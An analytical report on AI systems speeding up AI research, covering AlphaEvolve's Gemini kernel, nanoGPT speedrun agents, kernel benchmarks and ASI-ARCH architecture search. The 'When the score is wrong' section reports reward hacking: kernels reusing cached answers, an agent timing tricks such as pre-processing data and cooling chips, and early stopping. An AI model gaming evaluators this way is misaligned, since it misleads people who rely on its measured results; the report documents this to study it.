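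f × (1 − 1/s)

The kernel took up roughly 5 percent of Gemini's training time before it was sped up. If it now runs 1.23 times as fast, it needs about 81 percent of its former time, a saving of about 19 percent. For that saving to equal 1 percent of total training time, the kernel's original share must have been 0.01/0.187, or about 5.3 percent. If Google instead means that the kernel's running time fell by 23 percent, the share was about 4.3 percent.

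This limits how much training time a faster kernel can save. Doubling the kernel's original speed would have saved 2.7 percent, and a tenfold speedup 4.8 percent. Even an infinitely fast version could save only about 5 percent, so other kernels must be doing most of the matrix multiplication. A second 23 percent speedup would save about 0.8 percent, because the kernel now takes up a smaller share of training time. To save much more, AlphaEvolve would have to improve many other parts of the training stack.

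The 5 percent estimate assumes that the kernel's running time adds directly to the total. But chips often calculate while they exchange data with other chips. If part of the time saved in the kernel was spent waiting for data, the kernel's share could be larger than 5 percent.

The tiling rule behind this speedup doesn't depend on the mathematical result that drew much of the attention in 2025. In that result, AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications instead of 49, the first improvement of this kind in 56 years. But the method uses complex numbers, while neural networks mostly use ordinary ones. Davis points out that multiplying two complex numbers takes three ordinary multiplications, so for matrices of ordinary numbers the method may need anywhere from 50 to 144.

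The new rule changes only how a chip divides up a multiplication, so the engineers didn't have to check whether the kernel still did the right calculation. Gemini's architecture, training data and objective stayed the same, so the rule made Gemini cheaper to train but no more capable. Even if Google spent the saving on further training, the gain would be too small to show up on a benchmark.

### A circuit and an attention kernel

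For the third problem, AlphaEvolve worked on a circuit in the TPU's matrix multiplication unit. Engineers describe such circuits in a language called Verilog, which synthesis tools translate into a layout of logic gates. The aim was to reduce the circuit's area and power consumption without changing what it calculates. AlphaEvolve suggested a simple rewrite that removed some unnecessary bits. TPU designers confirmed that the circuit still worked correctly, and Google included the change in an upcoming TPU.

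The white paper adds that the synthesis tools independently found the same improvement, so the finished chip would probably have been much the same without AlphaEvolve. Finding the redundant bits earlier can still help the designers, but Novikov and colleagues give no figures for the area, power or time saved.

The fourth result concerns attention, the step in which a Transformer relates each token to others in the text. Most models compute it with a program called FlashAttention. Google's compiler translates this program into intermediate code, which engineers normally look at only to find bugs. AlphaEvolve edited the intermediate code directly and made the program 32 percent faster (up to 32.5 percent, according to Google DeepMind). It also achieved a 15 percent speedup in the code that prepares the program's inputs and processes its outputs.

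This code needed more checking than the tiling rule because an edit could easily change the result. The evaluator compared every version with the original on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs. The team optimized the code for a model that answers users' requests on GPUs, so the speedup applies to inference rather than training. The white paper doesn't name the model or report that Google put the new code into use.

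Only the tiling rule has a measured effect on the training of Gemini. Of the other three results, one saves computing capacity elsewhere, one speeds up inference, and one repeats what another tool had already found.

### What Google reported a year later

Google DeepMind's update *AlphaEvolve* (May 2026) lists many more uses. The company now regularly uses AlphaEvolve to design its next generation of TPUs. Jeff Dean, its chief scientist, describes a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it went straight into the new chips. This sounds more impressive than removing a few unnecessary bits, but the update doesn't say whether it is a different circuit or how much it saves.

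AlphaEvolve also found better cache replacement policies, the rules that decide which data a computer discards from its fast memory to make room for new data. This took two days, compared with months of work by people. In Spanner, one of Google's databases, AlphaEvolve reduced the extra data written to storage by 20 percent. All of these results make computing cheaper or save engineers time.

Some of the other examples are about more than cost. AlphaEvolve's changes to DeepConsensus, a Google model that corrects errors in DNA sequencing, reduced errors in detecting genetic variants by 30 percent. AlphaEvolve also improved a neural network for planning the flow of electricity, which then found workable solutions in more than 88 percent of cases, up from 14 percent. The advertising company WPP used AlphaEvolve to propose new architectures for models that predict how well a campaign will do.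 In Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius's *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (2026), WPP reports accuracy gains of 5 to 10 percent, after its own researchers had achieved only about 1 percent.

In these cases, the evaluator measured the quality of a model's output instead of its speed, and AlphaEvolve produced a better model. But each model had a narrow task and a clear measure of success. Google also mentions new building blocks for neural networks and methods for generating synthetic data in the update. Those could make a language model more capable, but Google gives no results for them and doesn't say whether Gemini uses them.

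The payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve on one of its largest Transformer models. According to Google DeepMind, the model now trains twice as fast and its quality has improved. The model learns from billions of payment events, according to Google Cloud's *Rex Lin*, a profile of the data scientist who led the project. The search lasted three weeks and went through nearly 6,000 candidate programs. Klarna's engineers told Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius that AlphaEvolve discovered "deep architectural rewrites no engineer would have tried".

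For Klarna's training speed to double, the parts that AlphaEvolve sped up must have accounted for at least half of the training time, by Amdahl's law. The search evidently had much more room for improvement than in Gemini's case, where it could change only one rule for one kernel. Klarna's pipeline may also have been less efficient to begin with, which would make a doubling easier, but Google's summaries don't describe the original code in enough detail to tell.

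It is also unclear what improved the model. InfoQ (2026) reports that Klarna kept the bit-exact reproducibility that financial regulation requires, which means that running the same code twice must give exactly the same model. The new code can still give a different model from the old code, and the higher quality suggests that it does. "Architectural" could refer to the structure of the neural network or of the software around it. The improvement might come from changes to the network, or Klarna might have used the higher speed to train for longer. Without the size of the improvement and a separate test of each change, Klarna's case is good evidence of faster training but only weak evidence that AlphaEvolve designed a more capable model.

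### The loop back into AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models and has helped to train the ones that later versions of it will use. Novikov and colleagues call the gains so far "moderate" and say that improvements take months to feed back into AlphaEvolve. Google first has to put a faster kernel into use, train a new model with it and then give that model to AlphaEvolve.

The ablations suggest that a better model makes AlphaEvolve better, since a small model alone did worse than the mixture. But the gap between a small model and a large one is much greater than any improvement a 1 percent saving in training time can produce. The white paper doesn't measure whether the savings AlphaEvolve found helped later versions of it find more.

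As a next step, the developers propose training future Gemini models on what AlphaEvolve discovers, so that the models learn to produce such solutions without a long search. This would be a more direct connection, since it would change what Gemini can do, but in the white paper it is still a proposal.

### What outsiders have been able to check

The production figures come from Google. Nobody outside the company has Gemini's training code, its record of jobs or the original tiling rule, so nobody else can repeat the measurements. The figures have since appeared in many places, including the page where Google Cloud offered AlphaEvolve to its first customers, but always with Google as the original source.

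Davis thought the engineering results seemed impressive but felt unable to judge them in depth, partly because Google had published too little and they were outside his expertise. He asked how much human time and computation the results had required, and how many attempts with different settings had failed. Google had published the 13 math problems on which AlphaEvolve beat the best known solution, but not the more than 37 on which it did not. The number of failures matters for the kernels too. If AlphaEvolve improved one kernel after failing on twenty others, its prospects for speeding up the rest of Gemini's training would be much worse than one would expect from the 23 percent figure.

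Davis saw no sign that AlphaEvolve had worked with any programming language other than Python, but the white paper reports that it edited the TPU circuit in Verilog. His complaint that AlphaEvolve can handle only a narrow range of problems is harder to dismiss, because its developers say its main limitation is that it needs an automatic evaluator.

Other researchers have reproduced AlphaEvolve's method more successfully than Google has documented its results. Several groups have built open versions, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025) introduces another and reports that it matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmarks, all mathematical problems whose solutions anyone can check. These results confirm that this kind of search works without Google's models, but they don't test the savings in Google's data centers. FICO claims that its conventional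 optimization software also improved on some of AlphaEvolve's mathematical solutions. FICO has an interest in the claim because it sells the software, but if the claim is true, some of the records didn't require a language model.

There is also independent evidence that language models can write useful kernels. Meta's KernelEvolve, which Jack Clark describes in *Import AI 439* (2026), uses GPT, Claude and Llama models to write kernels for the models that choose advertisements on Meta's platforms. As with FlashAttention, the aim is faster inference. Oak Ridge National Laboratory has used AlphaEvolve to write kernels for its supercomputer Frontier, with an evaluator that checks their numerical accuracy on the machine. In its statement in Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius's post, the laboratory calls this an encouraging first step but gives no figure for the speedup.

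*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a later study of experts using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, partly answers Davis's question about human effort. It found that the experts spent many months working out which constraints and scores would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions, and that they often learned what they should have asked for only after seeing the first results. A kernel's running time is much easier to specify, but somebody still has to choose realistic inputs and decide which parts of the code may change. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, reports speedups of 15 to 20 percent with AlphaEvolve, but its engineers remain responsible for the benchmark, the review and the decision to release.

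## Why speed is the easiest thing for AI to improve

AlphaEvolve could improve a Gemini kernel because the evaluator only had to time each new version. The strongest examples of AI improving the training stack all use a measure like this. A program calculates it, each trial is quick and takes little compute, and people rarely dispute the result.

Speed is easy to score because the old program already shows what the new one should do. An evaluator can run both on the same inputs, compare the outputs and measure the time. Nobody has to know in advance how the faster version will work. There is no such reference for a model meant to solve problems that no current model can solve. Someone has to collect those problems and decide how to grade the answers, and a laboratory has to train the model before it has any answers to grade.

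Good judgment also matters less when ideas can be scored cheaply and reliably. An agent whose ideas fail 97 percent of the time can still make steady progress if each failed idea costs a few cents and the evaluator rejects it.

### What one attempt costs

The table gives rough costs for one attempt at five scales, assuming that a chip costs $2.50 an hour. The last two rows also assume that the chips run at 40 percent of their peak speed, and the last row assumes 1,000 chips.

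| What is tested | Chips | Time | Cost | Attempts per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A kernel, compiled and timed | 1 | 10 seconds | under 1 cent | 60,000 |
| A training method, on a model with 124 million parameters | 8 | 90 seconds | $0.50 | 6,700 |
| A training method, on a model as good as OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 | 8 | 1.8 hours | $36 | 93 |
| An architecture, on a model with 7 billion parameters and 20 tokens per parameter | 64 | 64 hours | $10,000 | 2 or 3 |
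| A full pre-training run like that of the K2 flagship | 1,000 | 2 months | $3.7 million | none |

If one idea in 35 works, an agent that tries ideas one at a time would find a better kernel about every six minutes, and a better training method for the smallest model in under an hour. At 7 billion parameters, each success would take about three months and $360,000. At the scale of the K2 flagship, one success would take almost six years and $130 million. A laboratory can save time by running attempts in parallel, but it still has to pay for all of them.

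METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, makes the same distinction in a July study. It notes that a laboratory may have to spend millions of dollars on compute before it knows how well a new pre-training method works on a frontier model. METR expects other work, including more efficient post-training and inference, to be cheap to check. Laboratories test pre-training ideas on small models first, as the K2 team did with its batch size, but the results may not hold at full size.

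### From 3 times to 52 times faster

In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the training code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made the same code 52 times faster. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster, and calls Claude "superhuman" at this part of research.

Anthropic warns in a footnote against reading the figure as a real-world training speedup, because it depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. An ordinary engineer can make sufficiently wasteful code many times faster, but even the most skilled engineer can't do that with code that experts have tuned for years. Prime Intellect, a company that rents out computing power and trains its own models, reports in its August 2026 study *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* that the task also runs on a server without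 AI chips.

Each Claude model starts from the same code, so comparing their results shows that the models became much better at this kind of work within a year. The comparison with humans is less informative, because Anthropic doesn't say how far a researcher would get in a week.

Progress on the task has not made researchers replaceable either. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, rates the model's ability to do AI research as comparable to Claude Mythos 5's and says Opus 5 is "not close to substituting" for the company's researchers and engineers.

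### Seven hundred experiments in two days

Karpathy's autoresearch, released in March 2026, lets an AI agent edit one file, which contains the network, the optimizer and the training loop. The agent cannot change the file that prepares the data and measures the result. After each edit, the software trains the model for five minutes and measures the loss on text held out from training. The agent keeps the edit if the loss has fallen and otherwise reverts it.

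The fixed time limit makes very different edits comparable. A larger network may learn more from each token, but it processes fewer tokens in five minutes, and the final loss reflects both effects. Because of the limit, the agent will also reject any change that helps only in a longer run, such as a design with a steeper scaling exponent but no advantage at small scale.

The best-known results come from nanochat, Karpathy's code for training a small chatbot from scratch. He left an agent working on a 12-layer model for about two days. It tried roughly 700 changes and found about 20 that improved the model, freeCodeCamp reports, and the improvements added up when he combined them. A run on the full nanochat code with eight GPUs kept a larger share of the changes it tried, 29 of 276, according to *Karpathy just turned one GPU into a research lab* from Garry's List.

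The changes also worked in a model with 24 layers. nanochat's *Leaderboard* lists how long eight H100 chips take to train a model that beats GPT-2 on CORE, a combined score from 22 tests. The agent's changes cut this time from 2.02 hours to 1.80, or by 11 percent. All of the improvements in that record came from a private version of autoresearch. OpenAI trained the original GPT-2 for a week on 32 of Google's chips, for about $43,000.

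Fortune (2026) reports that critics accused Karpathy of rediscovering AutoML, a family of methods that large companies have used for years to search for good settings and network designs. Karpathy replied that the older methods were much weaker. Many AutoML systems choose their next trial by random variation or evolutionary search, whereas a language model can read papers and form a hypothesis. That is a big difference in principle, but the critics have a point about what autoresearch does in practice. In the controlled comparison, it mostly behaved like a search for better settings, which suggests that the agent makes little use of its ability to read papers and form hypotheses.

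An 11 percent gain is still useful, especially since Karpathy had already tuned the code by hand. It is also a much better guide to real training than a 52-fold gain on code that nobody has optimized.

### Two years of the nanoGPT speedrun

The nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest started by Keller Jordan, is harder because so many people have already worked on it. Contestants train a model with 124 million parameters on eight H100 chips and try to reach a loss of 3.28 as quickly as possible. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43, a factor of 31. Contributors also invented an optimizer, Muon, for the speedrun, and the developers of the large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later adopted it. An idea found with a test that takes little compute can therefore end up in a frontier model.

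In 2025, the best language models struggled to reproduce improvements from this history, even with detailed hints. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao et al., 2025) turned 19 of the improvements into tasks. In each task, an agent received the code of one record and had to reproduce the next, with hints that ranged from pseudocode to a description like one in a research paper.

A year later, agents were setting records. An April analysis by METR (2026) found that the official history credits four of the first 77 records jointly to an AI agent and a person. The agents fused operations into faster kernels, improved memory access and adjusted the training schedule. One agent, Station, discovered that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting for months. METR rated none of the four contributions as deep, but recent human contributions were often no deeper. Nobody has published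 how much compute these agents used, how many attempts failed or how much the people directed them.

In METR's July study, researchers gave six models up to five days and $10,000 each, including the cost of chips, and started them from the 78th record, a training run of about 86 seconds. They then reran each apparent improvement at least 40 times. The gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared because they had come from lucky runs. Claude Opus 4.8 had made training about 1.5 percent faster and GPT-5.5 about 1 percent faster, as much as one or two typical human contributions.

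To compare this with human work, METR defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the agent and a human expert achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better value only below that budget. METR concluded from interviews with two prolific contributors and an AI judge's estimates that people need about 16 hours, or $2,500, for each 1 percent improvement. That gives horizons of about $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5, compared with roughly $250,000 worth of human labor over the whole contest. These estimates are uncertain, and the horizon changes greatly with the assumed price of human work. For Opus 4.8, it falls to $120 if people need only $1,000 per 1 percent and rises to $14,400 if they need $10,000.

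The contest's maintainer would accept about 70 percent of the two models' ideas. His favorite was a new data loader that GPT-5.5 wrote after measuring where each training step lost time. But he described most of the changes as "fiddling with knobs" and thought they would be less useful for other models. METR's agents also had fewer improvements left to find than the early contestants, partly because their starting code already included contributions from earlier agents.

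#### Fewer steps instead of less time

Another track of the contest counts training steps instead of seconds. Contestants may change only the optimizer, the learning-rate schedule, the initial weights and a few related settings. A faster kernel doesn't help here, so any improvement comes from how the model learns.

In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code worked on this track for two weeks. They did about 10,000 training runs and used about 14,000 chip-hours, or $35,000 at the price assumed above. Claude Code reached 2,930 steps, compared with a human record of 2,990. Both agents were good at tuning settings and combining known methods, and they relied on ideas that people had recently published. When told to use only new ideas, they could not beat the baseline. Prime Intellect's staff intervened around 100 times,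 mostly to check on the agents, but sometimes to enforce the rules or steer them away from one method.

In August, Prime Intellect repeated the experiment without internet access and with 18 models, including GPT-5.5 and several newer ones. The agents started from a recipe that needs 3,290 steps. By then, the best known human result was 2,600 steps, a claimed record. Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726, closing 82 percent of the gap, while GPT-5.5 closed 8 percent.

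Most models had similar ideas, but the best ones ran better experiments. Weaker models gave up on an idea after one bad run, or took a crash caused by their own bug as proof that the idea didn't work. Stronger models repeated borderline tests and retried rejected ideas after the rest of the recipe had changed. Some of them worked out that the chips give slightly different results even with the same random starting point. This variation is smaller than the variation between starting points, so they could detect small improvements by testing two recipes from the same starting point.

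Prime Intellect was again surprised that none of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. It doesn't know whether the models are limited or the contest favors small, safe changes because they earn a reward sooner. In the August result, Fable 5 got most of the way to the human record without access to the records, which weakens the view that agents can only copy the latest one. The models may still have learned many of the techniques from papers in their training data.

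### Kernels

Kernels take the least time and computing power to test. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known public test of whether language models can write them. Each of its 250 tasks gives the model a piece of code in PyTorch, a common programming library for neural networks, and the model has to write a faster replacement. The tasks range from single operations to whole networks. The score, called fast_p, is the share of tasks for which the new code is correct and more than p times as fast as the original. In early 2025, the best models beat ordinary PyTorch on fewer than 20 percent of the tasks at the first attempt.

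By the end of that year, Meta reported that KernelEvolve produced correct code for all 250. A correct kernel can still be slow, so this result is not directly comparable with the earlier 20 percent. For Meta, saving labor may matter as much as speed. The company runs its models on several types of chip, including its own, and each type needs different kernels. Meta says KernelEvolve has shortened the work on a kernel from weeks to hours.

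Like Google's 23 percent figure for its Gemini kernel, these numbers come from the company that built the system. But anyone with the same chip can check a published kernel in minutes, which is how outsiders found one of the field's embarrassing mistakes.

### When the score is wrong

In February 2025, the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, an agent that writes kernels for Nvidia chips. Sakana claimed that the kernels were often 10 to 100 times as fast as ordinary PyTorch code. Programmers tested them, and one found that a supposedly much faster kernel was about three times slower.

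The evaluator was flawed because it left the original program's correct result in memory, where some of the generated kernels could reuse it. These kernels passed the correctness check without doing the calculation, which made them very fast. This is an example of reward hacking, which means raising a score without doing what the score is meant to measure. Sakana admitted the error and revised its paper. Later in 2025, it released robust-kbench, a stricter benchmark that tests kernels under more varied conditions.

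Hardware limits provide another check on measured speed. An H200 can read at most about 4.8 terabytes a second from its memory, so a kernel that has to read a gigabyte needs at least 0.2 milliseconds. If the evaluator reports a shorter time, either the kernel is skipping work or the clock is wrong.

Newer models exploit such gaps more cleverly. In *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* (2026), the research group Fulcrum asked agents to speed up the training of a small image classifier. The record was 1.98 seconds on one chip. Claude Fable 5 beat it by 22 percent on the evaluator's clock, and by 7.6 percent after Fulcrum removed the tricks and ran the solution 200 times.

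Fable had prepared some of the data before the clock started. It had also let the chip cool for 60 seconds so that it would run slightly faster, and in other runs it resubmitted nearly identical code, hoping to get a faster machine. The remaining 7.6 percent was a real advance. Fable trained on shrunken images first and switched to full size later, a method common in other image contests but new to this one. Claude Opus 4.8 had listed the same idea but never tried it, because it wrongly believed that the existing code already did this.

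After seeing agents cheat in early versions of its test, METR locked down the evaluator. The agent cannot edit the timer, and the software checks that the model is untrained when the clock starts. The agent's code must also return the model's predictions so that a protected program can calculate the loss itself. Even with these protections, agents found ways to follow the rules without making a useful improvement. Opus 4.8, for example, let the run stop at the first check where the loss reached the target. METR counts this as a mild form of reward hacking, and the maintainer rejected it.

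#### The dispute over AlphaChip

Even when a measurement is accurate, people can disagree about what to compare it with. In a 2021 paper in *Nature*, Google researchers led by Azalia Mirhoseini and Anna Goldie described a system, later named AlphaChip, that places large components on a chip. It uses reinforcement learning, with a reward that combines estimates of wire length, congestion and density. The paper reported layouts as good as or better than those of human experts in under six hours. Other researchers, some of them at Google, answered that older search methods such as simulated annealing did as well or better when properly tuned. A team at the University of California, San Diego, reached a similar conclusion in 2023 after rebuilding the system. Google replied that the team had skipped the pre-training on earlier chips and used far less compute, so it had not tested the same method.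 Google says it has used AlphaChip layouts in several generations of its TPUs, which is good evidence that they work but doesn't settle whether another method would have produced better ones. A kernel is easier to judge, because engineers can compare it with the one they were going to use.

### Whether capability can be scored the same way

Capability has automatic scores too. Programs grade most benchmarks, and the loss is available after every training run. Agents have sometimes done very well on scores unrelated to speed. In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude agents looked for ways to let a weak model supervise the training of a stronger one. They were scored on how much they closed the performance gap between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23 percent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent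 over 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute.

So the objection is right that the score agents work from doesn't have to measure speed, as long as they can check it often. But Anthropic adds that the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-size models. Capability scores usually take longer to measure and are noisier than speed scores. They are also easier to overfit, which means a system can do better on the test without getting better at the task.

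Tests of model quality are slower than tests of speed because developers have to train the model before they can test it. They can also be noisier, as the nanochat records show. Before the agent's improvements, Karpathy ran the same training command seven times with identical code. The models scored between 0.251 and 0.268 on CORE, where the threshold for matching GPT-2 is 0.2565. Four passed and three failed. Their average was only 0.0006 above the threshold, well within the uncertainty of about 0.002 for an average of seven runs.

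This much noise would mislead an agent that tries hundreds of ideas. The seven scores have a standard deviation of about 0.005. If an agent tested 700 useless changes once each with this score, the best would look like an improvement of about 0.016 by luck, assuming the noise is normally distributed. The real improvement from autoresearch was smaller, about 0.012. The agent could only find it because it used the much smoother loss as its score.

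Timing is also noisy, as METR's test with GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 showed, but short runs can be repeated to average out the noise. Forty repetitions of an 86-second run take about an hour, whereas repeating the K2 flagship's pre-training 40 times would cost about $150 million.

Overfitting is also easier to prevent for a kernel than for a model. Google held back half of its matrix shapes for a final test, and an evaluator can easily generate new random inputs. New exam questions for a model take people time to write, and old ones tend to end up in training data. Agents allowed to change the training data can also raise the score by adding text that resembles the questions, which can help a model pass without making it better at anything else.

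Measuring the loss avoids much of the noise, but it doesn't work for every kind of change. In March 2026, six days before the autoresearch record, Karpathy switched nanochat to a different collection of training text, which cut the record from 2.76 hours to 2.02. That 27 percent drop was more than twice the gain from the agent's 20 changes. A volunteer had discovered that the new text worked better, after Karpathy had tried several other collections without success. Because the new models were tested on different text, their loss couldn't be compared with the old one, and Karpathy had to rely on CORE, the score on which three of his seven identical runs failed.

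## Architectures designed by language models

Judging a new architecture requires training a model with it, so an agent that designs architectures gets the same slow, noisy feedback that Karpathy had when he changed nanochat's training text. Researchers automated part of architecture design long before language models could write code. In 2016, Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google trained a small network, the controller, to design other networks. For each layer, the controller picked settings, such as filter size, from lists that people had written. The software then trained the resulting network and used its accuracy as the controller's reward. This approach, called neural architecture search, found networks that could compete with hand-made ones, but it used an enormous amount of compute. Later methods needed much less. However, engineers still had to write the list of parts for every new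 kind of task, as Jeong, Kim and Kim point out in *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026). Several studies found that this list matters at least as much as the search method.

Older searches chose from a fixed list of parts, but a language model can design an architecture without one. An architecture is a program that specifies how a network turns its input into its output, and a language model can write that program directly, including computations that nobody thought to list. It can also take ideas from research papers. But code that runs is not always valid. A small mistake can give the new network access to the token it is supposed to predict, so its loss is very low even though it has learned nothing useful. These systems therefore need checks that the older searches mostly didn't need, because their parts were already tested.

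### Linear attention, DeltaNet and Mamba2

The best-known searches of this kind look for better versions of linear attention. In standard attention, each token looks back at every earlier token, so twice as much text takes about four times as much work. Linear attention does a fixed amount of work per token. The network keeps a memory of fixed size, a matrix S, and computes three lists of numbers for every token: a key k, a value v and a query q. In the simplest version, it stores the value under the key and then reads the memory with the query:

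S ← S + vkᵀ, output = Sq

A memory of fixed size can't hold everything, and values stored under similar keys blur together. DeltaNet, a design by human researchers, first looks up what the memory already returns for the key and stores only the difference:

S ← S + β(v − Sk)kᵀ

β, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of the difference between the new value and the value the memory returns is added to the memory. Suppose the memory returns 3 for some key of length 1, and the new value is 5. The simple rule adds 5, so the memory then returns 8. DeltaNet with β = 1 adds the difference, 2, so the memory returns 5.

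Mamba2, another human design, lets the whole memory fade a little before each new entry:

S ← αS + vkᵀ

The network chooses α, also between 0 and 1, separately for each token. Gated DeltaNet combines the fading with DeltaNet's correction.

### How ASI-ARCH searches

ASI-ARCH starts from DeltaNet's code and has language models repeatedly rewrite its attention layer. Liu, Nan and colleagues (2025) presented the system in *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery* as the first demonstration of "Artificial Superintelligence for AI research". The title refers to a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that human experts had not foreseen. The team has since given the paper a new title, trained larger models and repeated part of the search.

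The first of the system's three modules, the Researcher, proposes designs. It keeps the 50 best designs so far, draws a parent from the top ten and gives a language model four others as examples. The model writes down an idea and then changes the parent's code itself, because a second model given only the idea might build something else. Another language model compares the idea with the five most similar earlier ones and rejects it if it adds nothing new. Further checks test for code that would be too slow on long texts or would let the network use future tokens.

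The Engineer trains a small model with the new design. If the code crashes, the agent receives the error log and must fix the code itself. The module stops runs that take two or three times as long as others. It also discards any design whose loss is more than 10 percent below DeltaNet's, on the assumption that such a network has access to the answers.

To explain the result, the Analyst then compares the design with its parent and siblings and infers which change probably made the difference. This takes less compute than an ablation but is less reliable, since related designs often differ in several ways. It then describes the design's weaknesses and looks up matching advice in a collection of ideas that a language model extracted from nearly 100 papers on linear attention.

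A single score, called fitness, decides which designs become parents:

fitness = ⅓ [σ(Δloss) + σ(Δbenchmark) + judge]

The two Δ terms are the improvements over DeltaNet in loss and in benchmark scores. The S-shaped function σ maps no difference to 0.5 and large differences to values near 0 or 1, so one extreme result can't dominate. The third term is a language model's rating of the design's novelty, complexity and efficiency on a scale from 1 to 10, where DeltaNet counts as a 5 and Gated DeltaNet as a 10.

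The team added the judge to prevent reward hacking, but a third of the fitness depends on the judge's opinion, which no experiment tests. If the judge's rating rises from 5 to 8, the fitness rises by about 0.1. A design whose loss started equal to DeltaNet's would have to raise σ(Δloss) from 0.5 to 0.8 to gain as much from its loss alone.

The judge also becomes more important as the search goes on. *ASI-Evolve* (Xu, Mi and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by an overlapping team, describes the same search and reports that σ compressed the measured differences in later rounds. Benchmarks guided the early search, and "broader subjective refinement" followed. In the second half of the search, 78 percent of the successful designs built on designs from before round 900.

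### From 1,773 experiments to five models

In the first stage, ASI-ARCH ran 1,773 experiments with models of about 20 million parameters, each trained on a billion tokens. By the team's figures from July 2025, this took about 10,000 GPU-hours, or 5.6 per experiment. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, each experiment cost about $14.

The team then trained about 150 of the designs at 340 million parameters, again on a billion tokens, and called 105 of them state of the art. In the July version, these numbers were about 400 and 106. One design on the July list, SpectralContextMixer, had done much worse than DeltaNet in the first stage, with a loss of 5.15 against 4.57, so it should not have reached the second. It is not on the current list.

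For the final test, the team chose five designs and trained them at 1.3 billion parameters on 15 billion tokens. The final models in July had 340 million parameters.

"State of the art" is a weaker claim here than it sounds. The 105 designs beat DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet after training on about three tokens per parameter, far below the 20 or so that make the best use of compute. The baseline also stayed fixed during the search. Most new designs had a parent that was already better than DeltaNet, so a design could be worse than its parent and still count as a success. This may explain why, by the July figures, 1,350 of the 1,773 small models beat DeltaNet in both loss and benchmark scores, whereas only about 3 percent of autoresearch's changes improved on the version before them.

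The same problem affects the "scaling law for scientific discovery" announced in the July version, a chart showing that the number of state-of-the-art designs grows linearly with compute. A search that passed a fixed threshold at a constant rate would produce the same line, even if its best design never improved.

### How much better the finalists are

When the paper came out, some readers suspected that the winners were ordinary designs with lucky scores. The results at 1.3 billion parameters allow a partial check. The first three models in the table are human designs, and the other five are ASI-ARCH's finalists. The scores are average percentages of correct answers. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts Wikipedia text (lower is better) and equals e to the power of the average loss.

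| Model | 8 tests used in the search | 6 new tests | All 14 tests | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 55.76 | 44.74 | 51.04 | 17.00 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 55.09 | 44.28 | 50.46 | 16.84 |
| Mamba2 | 56.47 | 44.61 | 51.38 | 16.66 |
| PathGateFusionNet | 56.62 | 44.63 | 51.48 | 16.18 |
| ContentSharpRouter | 56.44 | 45.19 | 51.61 | 16.05 |
| FusionGatedFIRNet | 57.28 | 44.99 | 52.01 | 15.77 |
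| HierGateNet | 56.59 | 45.40 | 51.79 | 16.65 |
| AdaMultiPathGateNet | 55.74 | 44.93 | 51.11 | 16.26 |

The best finalist, FusionGatedFIRNet, beats DeltaNet by 0.97 points. Xu and colleagues call this nearly three times the gain of Mamba2, which beats DeltaNet by 0.34. But FusionGatedFIRNet beats Mamba2 by only 0.63 points, and it is the best of five attempts. The five finalists average 51.60, 0.56 points above DeltaNet and 0.22 above Mamba2. One finalist, AdaMultiPathGateNet, scores below Mamba2.

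Differences of this size are hard to tell from noise. Scores on QA4MRE, one of the new tests, differ by multiples of 0.83 points, which suggests that it has 120 questions. With so few, a model's score has a standard error of about 4.5 points, enough to shift its average over all 14 tests by 0.3. The results also include only one figure per model, without error bars, so it's unclear how much a second training run would differ. Karpathy's seven identical runs of nanochat differed by up to 1.7 points on CORE.

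BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, causes even larger swings. A program that always answered "yes" would score about 62 percent on it, and none of the models does much better than that. Between the 340-million-parameter and 1.3-billion-parameter versions, DeltaNet's score rose from 52.23 to 60.58, while Gated DeltaNet's fell from 60.12 to 53.98. These swings probably reflect how often each model answers "yes" more than what it understands, but they were large enough to reverse the order of the two designs in the overall averages. In the July results, BoolQ accounted for more than half of the best finalist's lead over DeltaNet. It also explains why AdaMultiPathGateNet falls behind Mamba2, since the two are about level on the other 13 tests.

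On average, the finalists beat DeltaNet by 0.77 points on the tests used in the search but by only 0.29 on the new ones. This drop could mean that the search overfitted to its tests, but the results are too noisy to tell. Most of the drop comes from one new test, QA4MRE, on which each finalist gave one or two fewer correct answers than DeltaNet. Without that test, the average gain on the new tests is 0.61. The finalists' average gain over Mamba2 is larger on the new tests (0.42) than on the old ones (0.06).

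Perplexity is better evidence for a real improvement because it is calculated from every word of a long text. All five finalists have lower perplexity than all three human designs at both 340 million and 1.3 billion parameters, although HierGateNet's lead over Mamba2 at the larger size is tiny. FusionGatedFIRNet's perplexity corresponds to a loss about 0.075 lower than DeltaNet's and 0.055 lower than Mamba2's. The finalists therefore probably predict text a little better than the human designs when trained on the same number of tokens.

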